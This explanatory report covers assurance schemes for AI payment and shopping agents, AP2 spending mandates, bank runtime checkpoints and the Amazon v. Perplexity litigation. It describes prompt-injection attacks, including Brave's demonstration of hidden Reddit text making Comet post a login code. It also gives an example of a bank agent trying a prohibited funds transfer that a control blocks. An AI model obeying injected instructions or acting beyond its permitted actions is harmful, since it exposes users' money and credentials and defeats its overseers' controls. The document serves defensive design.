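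At Level 2, Validated, the bank tests the agent in its own environment. The tests include ordinary tasks, tool failures, requests outside the agent's remit and prompt injections. The bank may then claim "no critical control failure under the conditions we tested".

At Level 3, Verified, a qualified independent assessor runs the same kind of tests and signs the result. A merchant or payment company that uses a Level 1 or Level 2 Profile still relies on the operator's word, though at Level 2 the operator must record its tests in enough detail for someone to repeat them.

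The assurance levels don't make one bank's results comparable with another's, because each bank tests agents in its own environment. The proposal includes a separate benchmark for comparison, in which an independent assessor runs agents through a shared environment with hidden scenarios that change over time. A good benchmark result doesn't raise an agent's assurance level, because the shared environment may differ from the one where the agent works.

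A bank can have stronger evidence for some parts of its claim than for others. The Profile therefore gives a level for autonomy, setting, actions and controls, in that order, and the headline level is the lowest of them. For an agent rated (3, 2, 3, 1):

headline level = min{3, 2, 3, 1} = 1

An independent assessor has verified this agent's autonomy and actions, and the bank has tested it in its setting. But the bank has only asserted that the controls exist, so if the agent's spending cap is one of them, nobody has checked that it is switched on. The average grade would be 2.25, which would suggest that someone had tested everything.

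If the bank tests the controls itself, the rating becomes (3, 2, 3, 2) and the headline rises to 2. Hiring an independent assessor for the controls alone would also give 2, because the bank's own tests of the setting would be the weakest evidence. The rule rewards a bank for fixing its weakest evidence first. But an agent rated (3, 2, 3, 1) has the same headline as one rated (1, 1, 1, 1), so anyone deciding whether to admit an agent should look at all four numbers.

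### The payment-exceptions agent

The authors give an example of an agent at a bank that deals with payment exceptions, which are payments that need someone's attention before they can go through. The vendor's own evaluation shows that the product handles reconciliation tasks reliably. The bank's managers have decided that no agent may move funds by itself. The bank's claim is:

S(D) = (T2, payment exceptions, {A1, A2, A3, A5}, {A7, A9}, C)

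The agent can read, analyse, draft and write internal records, and a person approves every material action. It can't contact anyone outside the bank or move funds. The bank has tested this claim itself, so the Profile is at Level 2.

The agent's credential refers to the Profile. When the agent calls the bank's payments platform, the platform can confirm which deployment is calling and what it may do. In the example, the agent then tries to move funds, and the control software blocks the call and logs it.

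The draft doesn't specify whether the blocked call should count against the agent. The call shows that the control worked, but also that the agent attempted something on its prohibited list. For the money-laundering agent, such an attempt would have failed a floor. A bank would need to settle this in advance, because otherwise the same log entry could support either renewing the Profile or withdrawing it.

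Later the vendor ships a new model. The change matches an entry on the invalidation list, so the Profile is not in force until the bank has retested the agent. The committee that oversees the bank's agents sees this the same day. The retest is needed because even a model that is better on average may be worse at staying within its limits. If the new version passes, the bank can issue a new Profile. If the vendor ships a model every few weeks, the bank will be retesting much of the time, unless the vendor lets it keep an older version.

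Under the draft, the bank decides whether the agent keeps working in the meantime. A platform that accepted only agents with a current Profile would reject the agent.

### Approval by habit

The payment-exceptions agent is in T2 because a person approves what it does. As proof of this, Hsu and colleagues want the approval log to show that the person takes time over decisions and sometimes edits or rejects what the agent proposes. They classify the agent as T3 if the person accepts everything by reflex, even when a software setting requires approval.

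At T2, a person is supposed to catch an error before it takes effect. If the clerk who releases a bank's wires approves every one without checking it, an incorrect wire goes out just as it would if the agent had sent it alone. Research on automation going back to Lisanne Bainbridge's work in 1983 has found that people become poor monitors of systems that usually work. A more accurate agent may make this worse, because the clerk sees fewer errors and has less reason to look for them.

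Approval logs alone may not show whether the clerk is checking the agent's proposals. Suppose she approves 100 wires a day, spends four seconds on each and hasn't rejected one in a month. She may have stopped reading, or the agent may have made no mistakes. To find out, the bank can plant incorrect proposals in her queue, such as a wire to the wrong account, and block them before any money moves. If she approves 19 out of 20, her review catches 5% of the planted errors.

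If the agent moves to T3, the bank now has to test whether the agent asks for help at the right moments, how long the person takes to respond and what the agent does while it waits. The clerk may be no better in this role. According to the draft, a well-designed T4 agent can be safer than a T3 agent whose human fallback is unreliable. The bank might do better to replace the clerk's click with a firm cap on what the agent can send.

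The paper acknowledges that nobody has yet established which patterns in a log should move an agent from one tier to the other. It also calls for safeguards for staff, since a manager could use planted errors to punish people.

Consumers can fall into the same habit. A woman whose shopping agent asks her to confirm each order may stop reading the requests after the first fifty correct ones. A bank can test whether a clerk is still paying attention by planting errors in the clerk's queue, but a shopping app that regularly tested its customers by offering them the wrong item would probably lose them.

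### Thousands of agents on one platform

Requiring a Profile for every deployment could create a great deal of work. The bank BNY reports that 20,000 of its employees are building agents on its internal platform. In a proposed Platform Baseline Profile, the bank would claim that no agent on the platform can exceed a certain autonomy tier, take actions outside a certain set, or access data it isn't authorized to see. Each agent's own Profile would then refer to the platform's. An independent assessor could verify the platform once, while most of the agents on it stayed at Level 1.

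This seems the best fit for a shopping agent that millions of people use, since the company behind it can't test each customer's copy separately. But a Baseline Profile covers only containment. It could support a claim that no customer's agent can spend above its cap, but not a claim that the agents buy the right things. One breach also voids the Profile of every agent on the platform, so a merchant that relied on these Profiles might have to turn away many customers at once.

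### Schemes that assess something else

Several other schemes offer certificates or levels for AI, and a merchant could easily mistake one for another.

The Agentic Product Maturity Ladder (MLCommons, 2025) is an earlier scheme that grades products. A product climbs the ladder for one task, such as booking a flight, by meeting reliability thresholds for a series of principles. In the version on MLCommons's website, the first two principles are whether the agent can do the task and whether it stays within the tasks it supports. A good result doesn't show that a bank or retailer has configured the product safely. Hsu and colleagues accept such results as supporting evidence for a Profile but not as a replacement for testing the deployment.

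AIUC-1 is closer to the Profile because its assessors test agents as well as reading documents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup, launched it in 2025, and Schellman was the first firm authorised to audit against it. Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) lists six areas that the standard covers: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. Schellman says certification usually takes four to eight weeks. AIUC looks for gaps in the applicant's controls and helps close them. It then tests the agent for problems such as invented answers, prompt injection and unsafe use of tools. An outside auditor reviews the evidence and decides whether the applicant conforms.

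The testing appears substantial. According to Sensiba, another audit firm that offers the certification, auditors review production code, configuration and logs, and the agent is tested with thousands of adversarial prompts. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes BSI's part as an audit of the organisation's governance, policies and operational controls. All three firms sell these audits, so none is a neutral judge of their quality.

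In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security specialist Lenny Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent to submit and which tools and data flows to include. He advises buyers to find out exactly what the audit covered, because a vague scope usually means the certificate won't cover what they use. He also notes that documents alone can satisfy some of the safety and society requirements. AIUC retests agents every quarter, but the certificate reflects only the annual audit, so buyers have to ask for the latest results. AIUC also accredits the auditors and sells insurance for the agents, which raises questions about conflicts of interest.

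An AIUC-1 certificate is still much better than nothing, because it shows that someone other than the vendor attacked the agent and looked at how the vendor runs it. But it doesn't show that a customer's configuration is safe, and a merchant can't assume that the tests included purchases.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. To certify an organisation, an accredited body audits its policies, responsibilities and processes. Manimbo and Sigman (2026) report in *AI Governance and ISO 42001 FAQs* that demand for the certificate rose sharply over the year to February 2026. They work for Schellman, which certifies companies against the standard. A good management system should make a reckless agent less likely, but Hsu and colleagues point out that the standard contains no claim about how any particular agent behaves. A company may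 therefore run a careful agent and a reckless one under the same certificate.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes AI Assurance Levels for audits of the companies that build the most capable models. Independent auditors would look at the whole company, including how it secures its models, uses them internally and makes decisions about safety. The levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, grade how much confidence an audit can provide. AAL-1 matches the best current practice. At AAL-2, the auditors see more non-public information and rely less on the company's statements. At AAL-4, they could rule out material deception by the company, but neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet.

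A strong audit of a model's developer is useful background for a merchant, because a flaw in the model can affect every agent built on it. But the audit doesn't show whether a startup that rents the model has given its shopping agent a sensible spending limit.

The level numbers in these schemes don't correspond. AAL-1 requires an outside auditor, while a Level 1 Profile involves no testing. A platform that asked for "at least Level 2" without naming the scheme could receive a bank's tests of its own agent or an outside audit of an entire AI company.

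The Cloud Security Alliance also has a draft certification for agents, and Sensiba lists the Alliance among the organisations that helped to develop AIUC-1. It would help if the organisations behind these schemes agreed on how to describe what each scheme assesses, even if they kept separate certificates.

### What the Profile's authors concede

The draft acknowledges several weaknesses. A Profile describes an agent at one moment, and the agent may drift before anyone tests it again. A test environment also leaves out some of the complexity of real use. Banks and vendors have an incentive to classify their agents favourably, for example by claiming T2 for an agent that belongs in T3. The draft proposes to limit this by classifying agents on evidence and treating unsupported claims as unprofiled, but pilots would have to show whether that is enough.

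Some banks may not be able to describe their agents fully. Published designs for safe agent deployment assume that the bank can list every tool an agent can use, which may be hard if it has a mixture of old systems. The draft says that a deployment the bank can't fully describe should get close scrutiny, whatever tier is claimed for it.

A Profile also leaves out fairness, data governance, compliance with consumer law and the overall adequacy of cybersecurity. An agent could meet all its floors and still steer customers towards products that earn its operator a commission, unless one of those floors was written to prevent this.

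Level 3 is the least developed part of the scheme, though it matters most to outsiders. The scheme doesn't yet specify who would qualify as an independent assessor, how to handle conflicts of interest or whether a registry should spot-check Profiles. Until it does, a payment company could ask for a Level 3 Profile but would have no agreed way to tell whether the assessor was qualified.

No bank appears to have announced that it has issued a Profile, and the draft reports no trials. AIUC-1 is further along. In October 2026 the American Institute of CPAs, the US accountants' body, partnered with AIUC on an assurance certification for AI systems and agents (Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). A month later the financial software company BlackLine said it was the first "agentic financial operations platform" to earn AIUC-1 certification (Bramwell (2026), in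 *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). These announcements show that companies want such certificates, but they contain no evidence that certified agents make fewer mistakes.

The work by Hsu and colleagues has the same gap, and they leave the question of which parts of a Profile best predict real incidents to future research. They plan to begin by checking whether two institutions describe the same deployment in the same words. Banks would then produce Level 1 Profiles for real agents and measure how much effort that takes. If the Profiles take too much effort or don't help anyone make a decision, the plan allows the work to stop there.

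## The case for limiting each transaction instead of certifying the agent

Nobody has yet shown that a Profile or a certificate predicts how an agent will behave. People who favor limiting each transaction think a platform doesn't need that prediction. If the agent buying the water filter cartridge can make only one purchase of up to $60, it can waste at most $60, even if it is careless or an attacker controls it.

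The average loss per purchase is the chance of a failure multiplied by its cost. A platform can estimate the chance by testing the agent, and can reduce the cost by limiting each transaction. Suppose an agent has a card with $5,000 of credit and fails in 2% of purchases, losing all $5,000 each time. Its average loss is $100 per purchase. With a $60 limit on each purchase, the average loss would be at most $60, even if the agent failed every time. The buyer also knows the $60 limit in advance, whereas someone would need to run hundreds of tests to establish the 2% failure rate and repeat them whenever the operator changed the model.

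Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops authentication standards. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can currently prevent prompt injection, so developers should treat every agent as a potential attacker. The protocol is meant to keep the worst financial outcome within limits the user has approved.

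### Who does what in AP2

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides a purchase among five roles:

- The shopping agent finds the product, fills the basket and carries out the purchase.
- The trusted surface is the screen where the user reads and approves what the agent may do, for example in a bank's app.
- The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, holds the user's payment details and releases them for approved purchases.
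- The merchant supplies the goods and confirms that the agent may buy them.
- The merchant's payment processor confirms that the payment belongs to this purchase.

The trusted surface must not use a language model. The merchant, the processor and the credential provider may use one to communicate, but ordinary code must do the checking. A hidden instruction on a product page can cause a language model to treat $140 as a bargain, but it can't change the result when code compares $140 with a $120 limit.

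A company may take on several of these roles, or all of them.

### Open and closed mandates

Suppose a runner wants his agent to buy running shoes for under $120 from either of two shops within 48 hours. In AP2, a Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a Payment Mandate covers how it may pay. Each begins as an open mandate, which contains limits, and ends as a closed mandate, which refers to one particular basket. If the runner waited to see the final basket, he could skip the open mandates and sign the closed ones himself.

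He would rather go to bed, so the purchase goes like this:

1. The agent drafts the two open mandates and puts its own public key in them.
2. The trusted surface shows him the draft. He approves it, for example with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs both mandates.
3. During the night the agent finds a pair for $110 at the first shop. The shop signs a record of the basket and the price.
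4. The agent signs a closed Checkout Mandate and a closed Payment Mandate for that basket with its private key.
5. The agent sends the open and closed Payment Mandates to the credential provider, which compares the payment with the limits and issues a payment token.
6. The agent sends the token and the two Checkout Mandates to the shop. The shop checks the basket against the limits and passes the token to its processor.
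7. The processor checks that the payment belongs to this basket. It then issues a signed receipt for the payment, and the shop issues one for the order.

| Record | Contents | Signed by | Checked by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Checkout Mandate | Permitted shops and products | The runner, through the trusted surface | Shop |
| Open Payment Mandate | Limits on amount, payee, card and date | The runner, through the trusted surface | Credential provider, card network and processor |
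| Checkout record | The basket and its price | Shop | Shop, against the current basket |
| Closed Checkout Mandate | Hash of the checkout record | Agent | Shop |
| Closed Payment Mandate | Amount, payee, card and the same hash | Agent | Credential provider, card network and processor |

### How a hash ties the payment to one basket

Both closed mandates contain the hash, a short fingerprint of the shop's signed record. If the shop later raised the price from $110 to $119, the new record would have a different hash and the payment would no longer match it. For the same reason, a thief who copied the closed Payment Mandate couldn't use it to pay for a television. Copying the open mandates wouldn't help much either, because only the agent's private key can produce closed mandates that match them.

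The hash also protects the runner's privacy, because the companies handling the payment can match it to an order without learning what he bought. They might still try to guess his basket by hashing likely ones until one matched. AP2 therefore requires the shop to use a signature method with a random element, so that two signatures on the same basket differ.

This privacy limits what the credential provider can check. It can refuse a payment of $140, but it can't tell whether a payment of $110 is for shoes or a blender. Only the shop checks the products, and it wants to make the sale. A dishonest shop could skip the check and still get paid. The runner could then use the mandates and receipts as evidence in a dispute, but AP2 leaves the rules for deciding disputes to others.

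### Testing the running-shoes mandate

The runner's instruction has to become limits that software can check. AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines limits on the size of a payment, the total spent, how often the agent may pay, the payees, the cards and the dates. "Under $120" becomes a maximum of 11,999 cents. Developers could easily enter the wrong amount, since the documentation specifies whole cents but gives 100.50 as an example. Entering 120 would set a limit of $1.20.

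Limiting the purchase to running shoes is harder. AP2's *Checkout Mandate* can limit which shops and products are allowed, but it identifies products by their individual product numbers and has no category for running shoes. The agent has to search first and list every pair it considers acceptable. If it lists forty, the runner probably won't check them all, so he could approve an unsuitable pair before the purchase begins.

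The table shows what happens when the agent tries various purchases, assuming the list is sound, he has already signed for one pair, and everyone makes the required checks.

| Attempted purchase | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A listed pair for $140 | Blocked | Over the maximum |
| A listed pair for $90 from a third shop | Blocked | The shop isn't permitted |
| A listed pair for $110 after 50 hours | Blocked | Too late |
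| A $110 blender from a permitted shop | Blocked | Not on the product list |
| A listed pair for $112 plus $10 delivery | Blocked | The payment is $122 |
| A listed pair for $115 that falls apart in a month | Allowed | Within every limit |
| A listed pair for $119 that the other shop sells for $70 | Allowed | Within every limit |

The runner might have been happy to pay for delivery, which would make the refusal of the $122 purchase a false decline. A good shopping agent should avoid mistakes like the last two purchases, but the mandate can't prevent them because it has no requirement for quality or value for money. The runner could lower the maximum to $80, but then the agent might find nothing.

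The agent could also buy the same shoes twice by presenting the same open mandates at two shops, each of which would see a valid order for one pair. The shopping agent is supposed to wait until one order has failed before it signs another. Credential providers, networks and processors may refuse overlapping mandates, but AP2 doesn't require them to. It is surprising that AP2 relies on the agent here, since its designers treat the agent as a potential attacker. They say ordinary code should control the signing, which protects against a manipulated model but not a dishonest developer.

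Many small purchases can also get through if the runner sets no total. Suppose he lets the agent buy running gear whenever it sees fit, with the same $120 maximum for each payment. Forty $50 orders would each be within the limit but would cost him $2,000 altogether. A total budget of $120 would block the third order, which would bring his spending to $150. Someone has to track the total, which may be difficult if the mandate permits cards from two providers and each sees only its own payments.

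Limits per shop have a similar weakness. In the payment firm Dakota's system, each payee has its own budget unless the mandate has an overall ceiling. A budget of $120 per shop would permit a total of $240 across the runner's two shops and $1,440 across twelve. Dakota therefore requires a ceiling on the total amount or number of payments before anyone can add a payee.

Limiting each transaction doesn't prevent losses spread across many customers. If a hidden instruction on a popular product page led 100,000 agents to buy a worthless pair of shoes for $110, the buyers would lose $11 million without any agent exceeding its limit. Someone who can see many customers' purchases, such as a card network, would have to notice the pattern. Mandates also protect only the person paying. A reseller who wants 500 pairs of a limited edition can sign 500 valid mandates for his own agents. To stop him, the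 shop has to enforce its own limit per customer, which requires knowing who its customers are.

### Limits attached to the card

A mandate is useful only if the other party can read it. AP2 is designed to work with the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a standard for communication between agents and shops. Under UCP, an agent and a shop use AP2 mandates only if both have declared support for them. Many shops will take years to declare support, if they ever do.

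An agentic token works at more shops because it fits the card fields of an ordinary checkout. Every payment passes through the card network and the issuer, so they can enforce the token's limits on amount, merchant and date. But an ordinary payment request doesn't list the products, so a token limited to $120 at two shops would still pay for the blender.

Even this is much safer than giving the agent a card number, which is usually limited only by the customer's available credit. JPMorgan Chase is blocking agents from shopping with credit card details that its customers have given them, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026).

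Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent*, a draft specification developed with Google, adds a record of what the customer asked for. According to a summary by Legal Context Protocol, the record has three layers. The card issuer signs the first, which connects the customer to a card and lasts about a year. The customer signs the second, which contains the limits, and the agent signs the third when it makes a purchase. The limits are similar to AP2's and include the permitted shops, products, payees and amounts.

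Anyone with the record can check whether the agent stayed within its instructions. A network could refuse a payment that fails the check, and a merchant could ask the customer to confirm it. The Paypers reports that the framework is meant to give merchants enough information to judge whether they need that confirmation. But the record doesn't stop a payment unless someone checks it in time.

The limits also cover only the transaction itself, not outside conditions at the moment of purchase, such as whether the source of funds has enough money. A proposal submitted to the IETF, the internet standards body, would add a way to write such conditions into the mandate.

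### Checking each action inside a bank

A bank that runs its own agents can put a checkpoint between them and the systems that move money, so it doesn't have to rely on shops to check anything. On 3 July 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, worked with a group of financial and technology firms to publish a design for such a checkpoint. The white paper is called *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime*, or SAFR.

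Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes the steps. The agent first declares what it intends to do, why, and on what evidence. The checkpoint looks the agent up in a registry to confirm its identity. It then compares the proposed action with the institution's rulebook, which can include the customer's mandate, the bank's policies and regulatory requirements. Finally, it chooses one of four outcomes:

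- It executes the action automatically.
- It lets the action proceed but flags it for monitoring.
- It escalates the action to a person.
- It denies the action.

The checkpoint records each decision in a log that nobody can alter without leaving a trace.

For example, a bank might let an agent pay a familiar supplier $8,000 automatically but ask a person to approve $30,000. It might allow but flag a $200 payment to a new supplier, and refuse any payment to a company under sanctions. The bank can change its rules as soon as it learns of a new fraud, whereas a signed mandate is fixed until the user signs a new one. The bank can also consider other activity on the account, so it could stop the fortieth $50 order even if the customer never set a total spending limit.

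Fintech News Singapore describes two ways to install the checkpoint. The agent can produce the record itself before each action, or a gateway can intercept the agent's calls to outside systems. The gateway seems safer against a manipulated agent, which might describe its action falsely or fail to declare it. But the gateway has only the information in the call, which may not include the agent's reason for the payment.

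Charltons Quantum's *Singapore*, a commentary on the white paper, argues that assurance has to attach to the action as well as the model, because even a perfectly assessed model can take a forbidden action once it is in use. This is a good reason to have a checkpoint for each transaction, but the agent still needs to be assessed. If a poor agent proposes hundreds of doubtful payments a day, the bank either blocks useful work or sends its staff so many requests that they stop reading them.

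SAFR is not regulatory guidance, and Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that it doesn't set supervisory expectations or anticipate future ones. Charltons Quantum still advises firms in Singapore to expect questions about SAFR in future inspections, because earlier voluntary frameworks there later shaped the regulator's conversations with firms. Both could be right, since a bank may have no duty to follow SAFR but still find it awkward to explain why it has nothing similar.

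### The Kinexys and Hyundai Card trial

A trial announced in November 2026 applied the same idea to company payments. J.P. Morgan's blockchain unit Kinexys and the South Korean company Hyundai Card simulated transfers between fictional foreign subsidiaries, according to *AI 혁신 '룰 메이커' 정태영⋯현대카드, 차세대 금융거래 기술 잇단 검증* (홍, 2026). Each subsidiary had to keep a minimum balance in its account. When one fell short, agents arranged for another subsidiary to convert the missing amount into the right currency and send it, without a person checking the balance or ordering the transfer.

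Hyundai Card planned the scenario and set up the agents' permissions and controls. Kinexys built the agents and the security system that checks identities and verifies transactions.

Suppose a subsidiary must hold $100,000 and has only $80,000. If a signed mandate allows trades of up to $25,000 and requires approval above that, the checking system can execute a request for $20,000 and send a request for $60,000 to a person for approval. It can also refuse a request to send the money to an account that isn't in the mandate. Treasury work suits this method because subtraction gives the right amount, so a rule can catch most bad requests. The method is less suited to buying something like running shoes, because no such rule can identify a good pair.

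The trial is weak evidence about safety because it used fictional companies, and 홍 doesn't report whether Kinexys refused any requests or whether anyone tried to manipulate the agents. Hyundai Card says it plans to extend the partnership to in-car payments, which would be a harder test.

### Who vouches for the key?

Kinexys had built the trial's agents itself, so it had little trouble deciding which ones to recognise. But a shop on the open web may receive a mandate signed with a key it has never seen. The signature shows that the key's holder approved the limits, but the shop needs someone it trusts to confirm that the holder is whoever runs the agent. Supporters of registries and certificates reply that limits therefore don't remove the need to trust an outside party.

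The limits depend on the security of the key that signs the open mandates. A thief who stole the agent's key and the open mandates could still buy only what the runner had approved, but someone who controlled the signing key could write new mandates, with a maximum of $12,000 and any shop on the list.

AP2 offers two ways to establish trust in a signed mandate. In the first, an issuer such as the runner's bank gives him a credential, and the shop trusts the issuer to ensure that nobody can sign with it unless he has seen and approved the mandate. He can use the same credential with many agents, and the shop doesn't need to know any of them. In the second, the company that provides the agent signs on behalf of its customers. Customers then don't need a credential in advance, but each shop must decide which agent companies to trust. A shop could use a registry like Visa's to decide, but it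 would still be relying on the company to obtain consent honestly, which proof of the company's name and address doesn't establish.

The second arrangement also concentrates the risk, because the company may run the shopping agent, the trusted surface and the wallet, so a failure there could defeat several checks at once. AP2 requires the company to keep the signing key out of the agent's reach, but a shop can't tell from a signature whether it has done so. An outside audit of how the company stores and uses the key would be valuable, even to someone who thinks certifying the agent's shopping skills is pointless.

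The bank-issued credential is the better choice for someone who wants limits to replace certification. A shop that accepts credentials from twenty banks and wallets doesn't have to assess 1,000 agents, and an unknown developer's agent could buy there on its first day. The shop would still need a trustworthy list of those twenty issuers and a way to find out quickly if one had lost control of its keys.

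## The case for letting people use any agent they choose

A shopper buying water filter cartridges can use a credential from her bank to prove that she approved the purchase, whichever agent she used, but the shop can still refuse to serve the agent. Supporters of user choice think a shop shouldn't refuse an agent just because it is a program. The shopper is already allowed to log in, compare cartridges and pay, and software that does this for her gets no access that she doesn't have herself.

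Perplexity, which makes an AI browser called Comet, compares an agent to hired help. When Amazon sued it in November 2025, Perplexity accused Amazon of not believing in people's right to have an assistant act for them, Payments Dive reports. The comparison only partly supports Perplexity's case, because a shop can also ask a personal shopper to leave.

### Who loses when a platform picks the agents

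A marketplace that approves agents may also compete with them. Amazon has its own shopping chatbot, Rufus, and in 2025 it began testing Buy For Me, which buys products from other companies' websites, according to the marketing trade site PPC Land. Amazon also earned about $56 billion from advertising in 2024, and an agent that goes straight to the cheapest suitable product may ignore sponsored listings. In its appeal, Perplexity argued that Amazon was stifling competition to promote its own AI tools, as Atkins reports in *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (2026). Perplexity has an interest in making that argument, but Amazon has the incentive whether or not it acted on it. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a marketplace blocked an agent for security or for profit.

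Even a neutral gatekeeper would favour large companies, because much of the cost of certification is fixed. If a certificate costs $20,000, a developer with 2,000 users pays $10 per user, while one with 20 million pays a tenth of a cent. Someone who runs open-source software at home may not be able to apply at all. Visa, for example, asks applicants to its registry about their company and its business identifiers.

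The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union warned in a brief in the Amazon case that Amazon's reading of the hacking laws would also discourage journalists and researchers from using automated tools in the public interest. The Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026) summarises the brief.

### How Comet shops on Amazon

Judge Milan Smith describes how Comet works in his opinion for three judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States (*Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Smith, 2026).

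Comet runs on the user's computer, like Google Chrome, and has an optional agent called the Assistant. When a user asks for an item on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Comet then requests the next page from Amazon, so Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's.

The Assistant uses the same links, buttons and forms as a person. As the blog Educated Guesswork points out, a website's owner therefore doesn't have to build anything for the agent, but also has no say in whether people use one. Perplexity chose not to label the Assistant in Comet's user agent string. Amazon could have used such a label to block it.

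Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products could not enter Amazon's store. According to the complaint, as recounted by PPC Land, Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025, and Perplexity released an update that got around it within 24 hours. The two companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly altered the label. On 31 October, Amazon's lawyer sent a *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), accusing Perplexity of persistently refusing to operate transparently. Amazon sued days later and compared Perplexity to a trespasser who uses code instead of a lockpick, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025).

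### The injunction of March 2026

Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. To win under the CFAA, it had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation, obtained information by doing so and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

On 9 March 2026, District Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, which applies until trial, though she called the case a close one. She found strong evidence that Comet entered password-protected accounts with the customer's permission but without Amazon's. She ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems and to destroy the Amazon data they had obtained, according to the law firm Jones Day (2026). The Ninth Circuit paused the order on 17 March, before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let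 Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

### The ruling of 4 August

The appeals court cancelled the injunction because Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity had "accessed" its computers. In an earlier case, the Supreme Court had defined access as entering a computer system or a part of one. The CFAA applies to "whoever" does this, meaning a person or a company. The judges regarded the Assistant as a tool and decided that the user, not Perplexity, was entering Amazon's system with it. Receiving screenshots and sending instructions did not, by themselves, mean that Perplexity had entered Amazon's servers.

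Amazon relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, in which the Ninth Circuit held a company liable for causing messages to go out on Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop. But that court had assumed access without discussing it. Perplexity cited *Meta v. BrandTotal*, about a browser extension that recorded data Facebook had already sent to its users. The judges thought the Assistant did more than the extension, because it navigates the site.

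Neither case settled the matter, so the judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour. They noted that under Amazon's reading of the statute, Comet's users might be criminally liable for helping Perplexity gain access.

Amazon's best argument was that when a customer types "buy me a filter cartridge", Perplexity's servers, not the customer, determine which links to click. Amazon therefore described users as intermediaries between Perplexity and Amazon's store, according to MediaPost's *Perplexity Presses Appeals Court To Scrap Amazon Ban*. The court's answer depended largely on where the requests came from. That is a sensible way to read a statute about entering computers, but it doesn't settle who is responsible for what an agent does.

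The judges also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon said the Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method, but customers had chosen to use it and might not blame Amazon. Only one of the security risks Amazon's expert described involved a shopping website, and that website wasn't Amazon. This finding concerns the evidence in one case and doesn't establish that browser agents are safe.

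### What the ruling leaves open

The ruling concerns a preliminary injunction, so Amazon can still try to prove its case at trial. Smith lists several matters that the court did not decide:

- whether Perplexity might control the Assistant closely enough to count as entering Amazon's servers, if new facts emerged
- whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions in other ways, for example under tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as trespass
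- whether Amazon could meet the other requirements of the CFAA, such as the loss of $5,000.

According to a footnote, Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Those terms bind the customer, so Amazon may be able to close her account if she sends an agent. She could lose her order history and membership benefits, and many people would stop using the agent to avoid that.

The ruling also doesn't settle the question of agents that run on a company's servers. The agent buying the filter cartridge runs on a rented cloud server, so its requests reach the shop from there. If an AI company operates that server, its computers communicate directly with the shop's, which Perplexity's computers never did. A court might still decide that the customer is the one entering, especially if she rents the server herself.

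The result is odd from a safety standpoint, because a developer could improve its legal position by moving the browser from its own servers to the customer's laptop, even if the agent kept making the same purchases and the same mistakes.

### Amazon turns to contract law

On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling, arguing that it had weakened website owners' ability to set terms for powerful and possibly destructive agents (MediaPost, *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*, 2026). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

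Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers showed to be false (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). If Amazon can prove that, it may have the new facts that the judges said could change the outcome. The complaint also relies on contract law rather than hacking law.

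Amazon had begun blocking Meta's assistant, Muse, the evening before. People who sent Muse to Amazon saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent violated the Conditions of Use they had agreed to. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too. So the ruling stopped Amazon from using the CFAA against Comet, at least for now, but it did not give any agent a right to enter Amazon's site.

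### What Amazon gets right

Amazon blocked Muse, citing security, privacy and transparency, according to *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026). Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. It complained that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta says Muse can use those details without seeing them.

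The security concern is serious. In August 2025 Brave, whose browser competes with Perplexity's Comet, showed that hidden text in a Reddit comment could take over Comet when a user asked for a summary of the page. In the demonstration, Comet fetched a one-time login code from the user's email and posted it on Reddit. An agent that works inside a logged-in Amazon account can reach the customer's saved cards and addresses, so a similar attack there could cost the customer money. Digital Commerce 360 (2025) reports that Perplexity says it stores login details only on the user's device. That doesn't prevent such an attack if the agent is already logged in.

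Amazon is also right that agents should identify themselves. The woman with the water filter can use her own agent without hiding it, and a shop that knows an agent is present can watch for manipulation. But Amazon wanted this so that it could block the Assistant. Developers will keep hiding their agents if shops turn away those that identify themselves, so a rule requiring identification will probably work only if shops also need a reason to refuse an agent.

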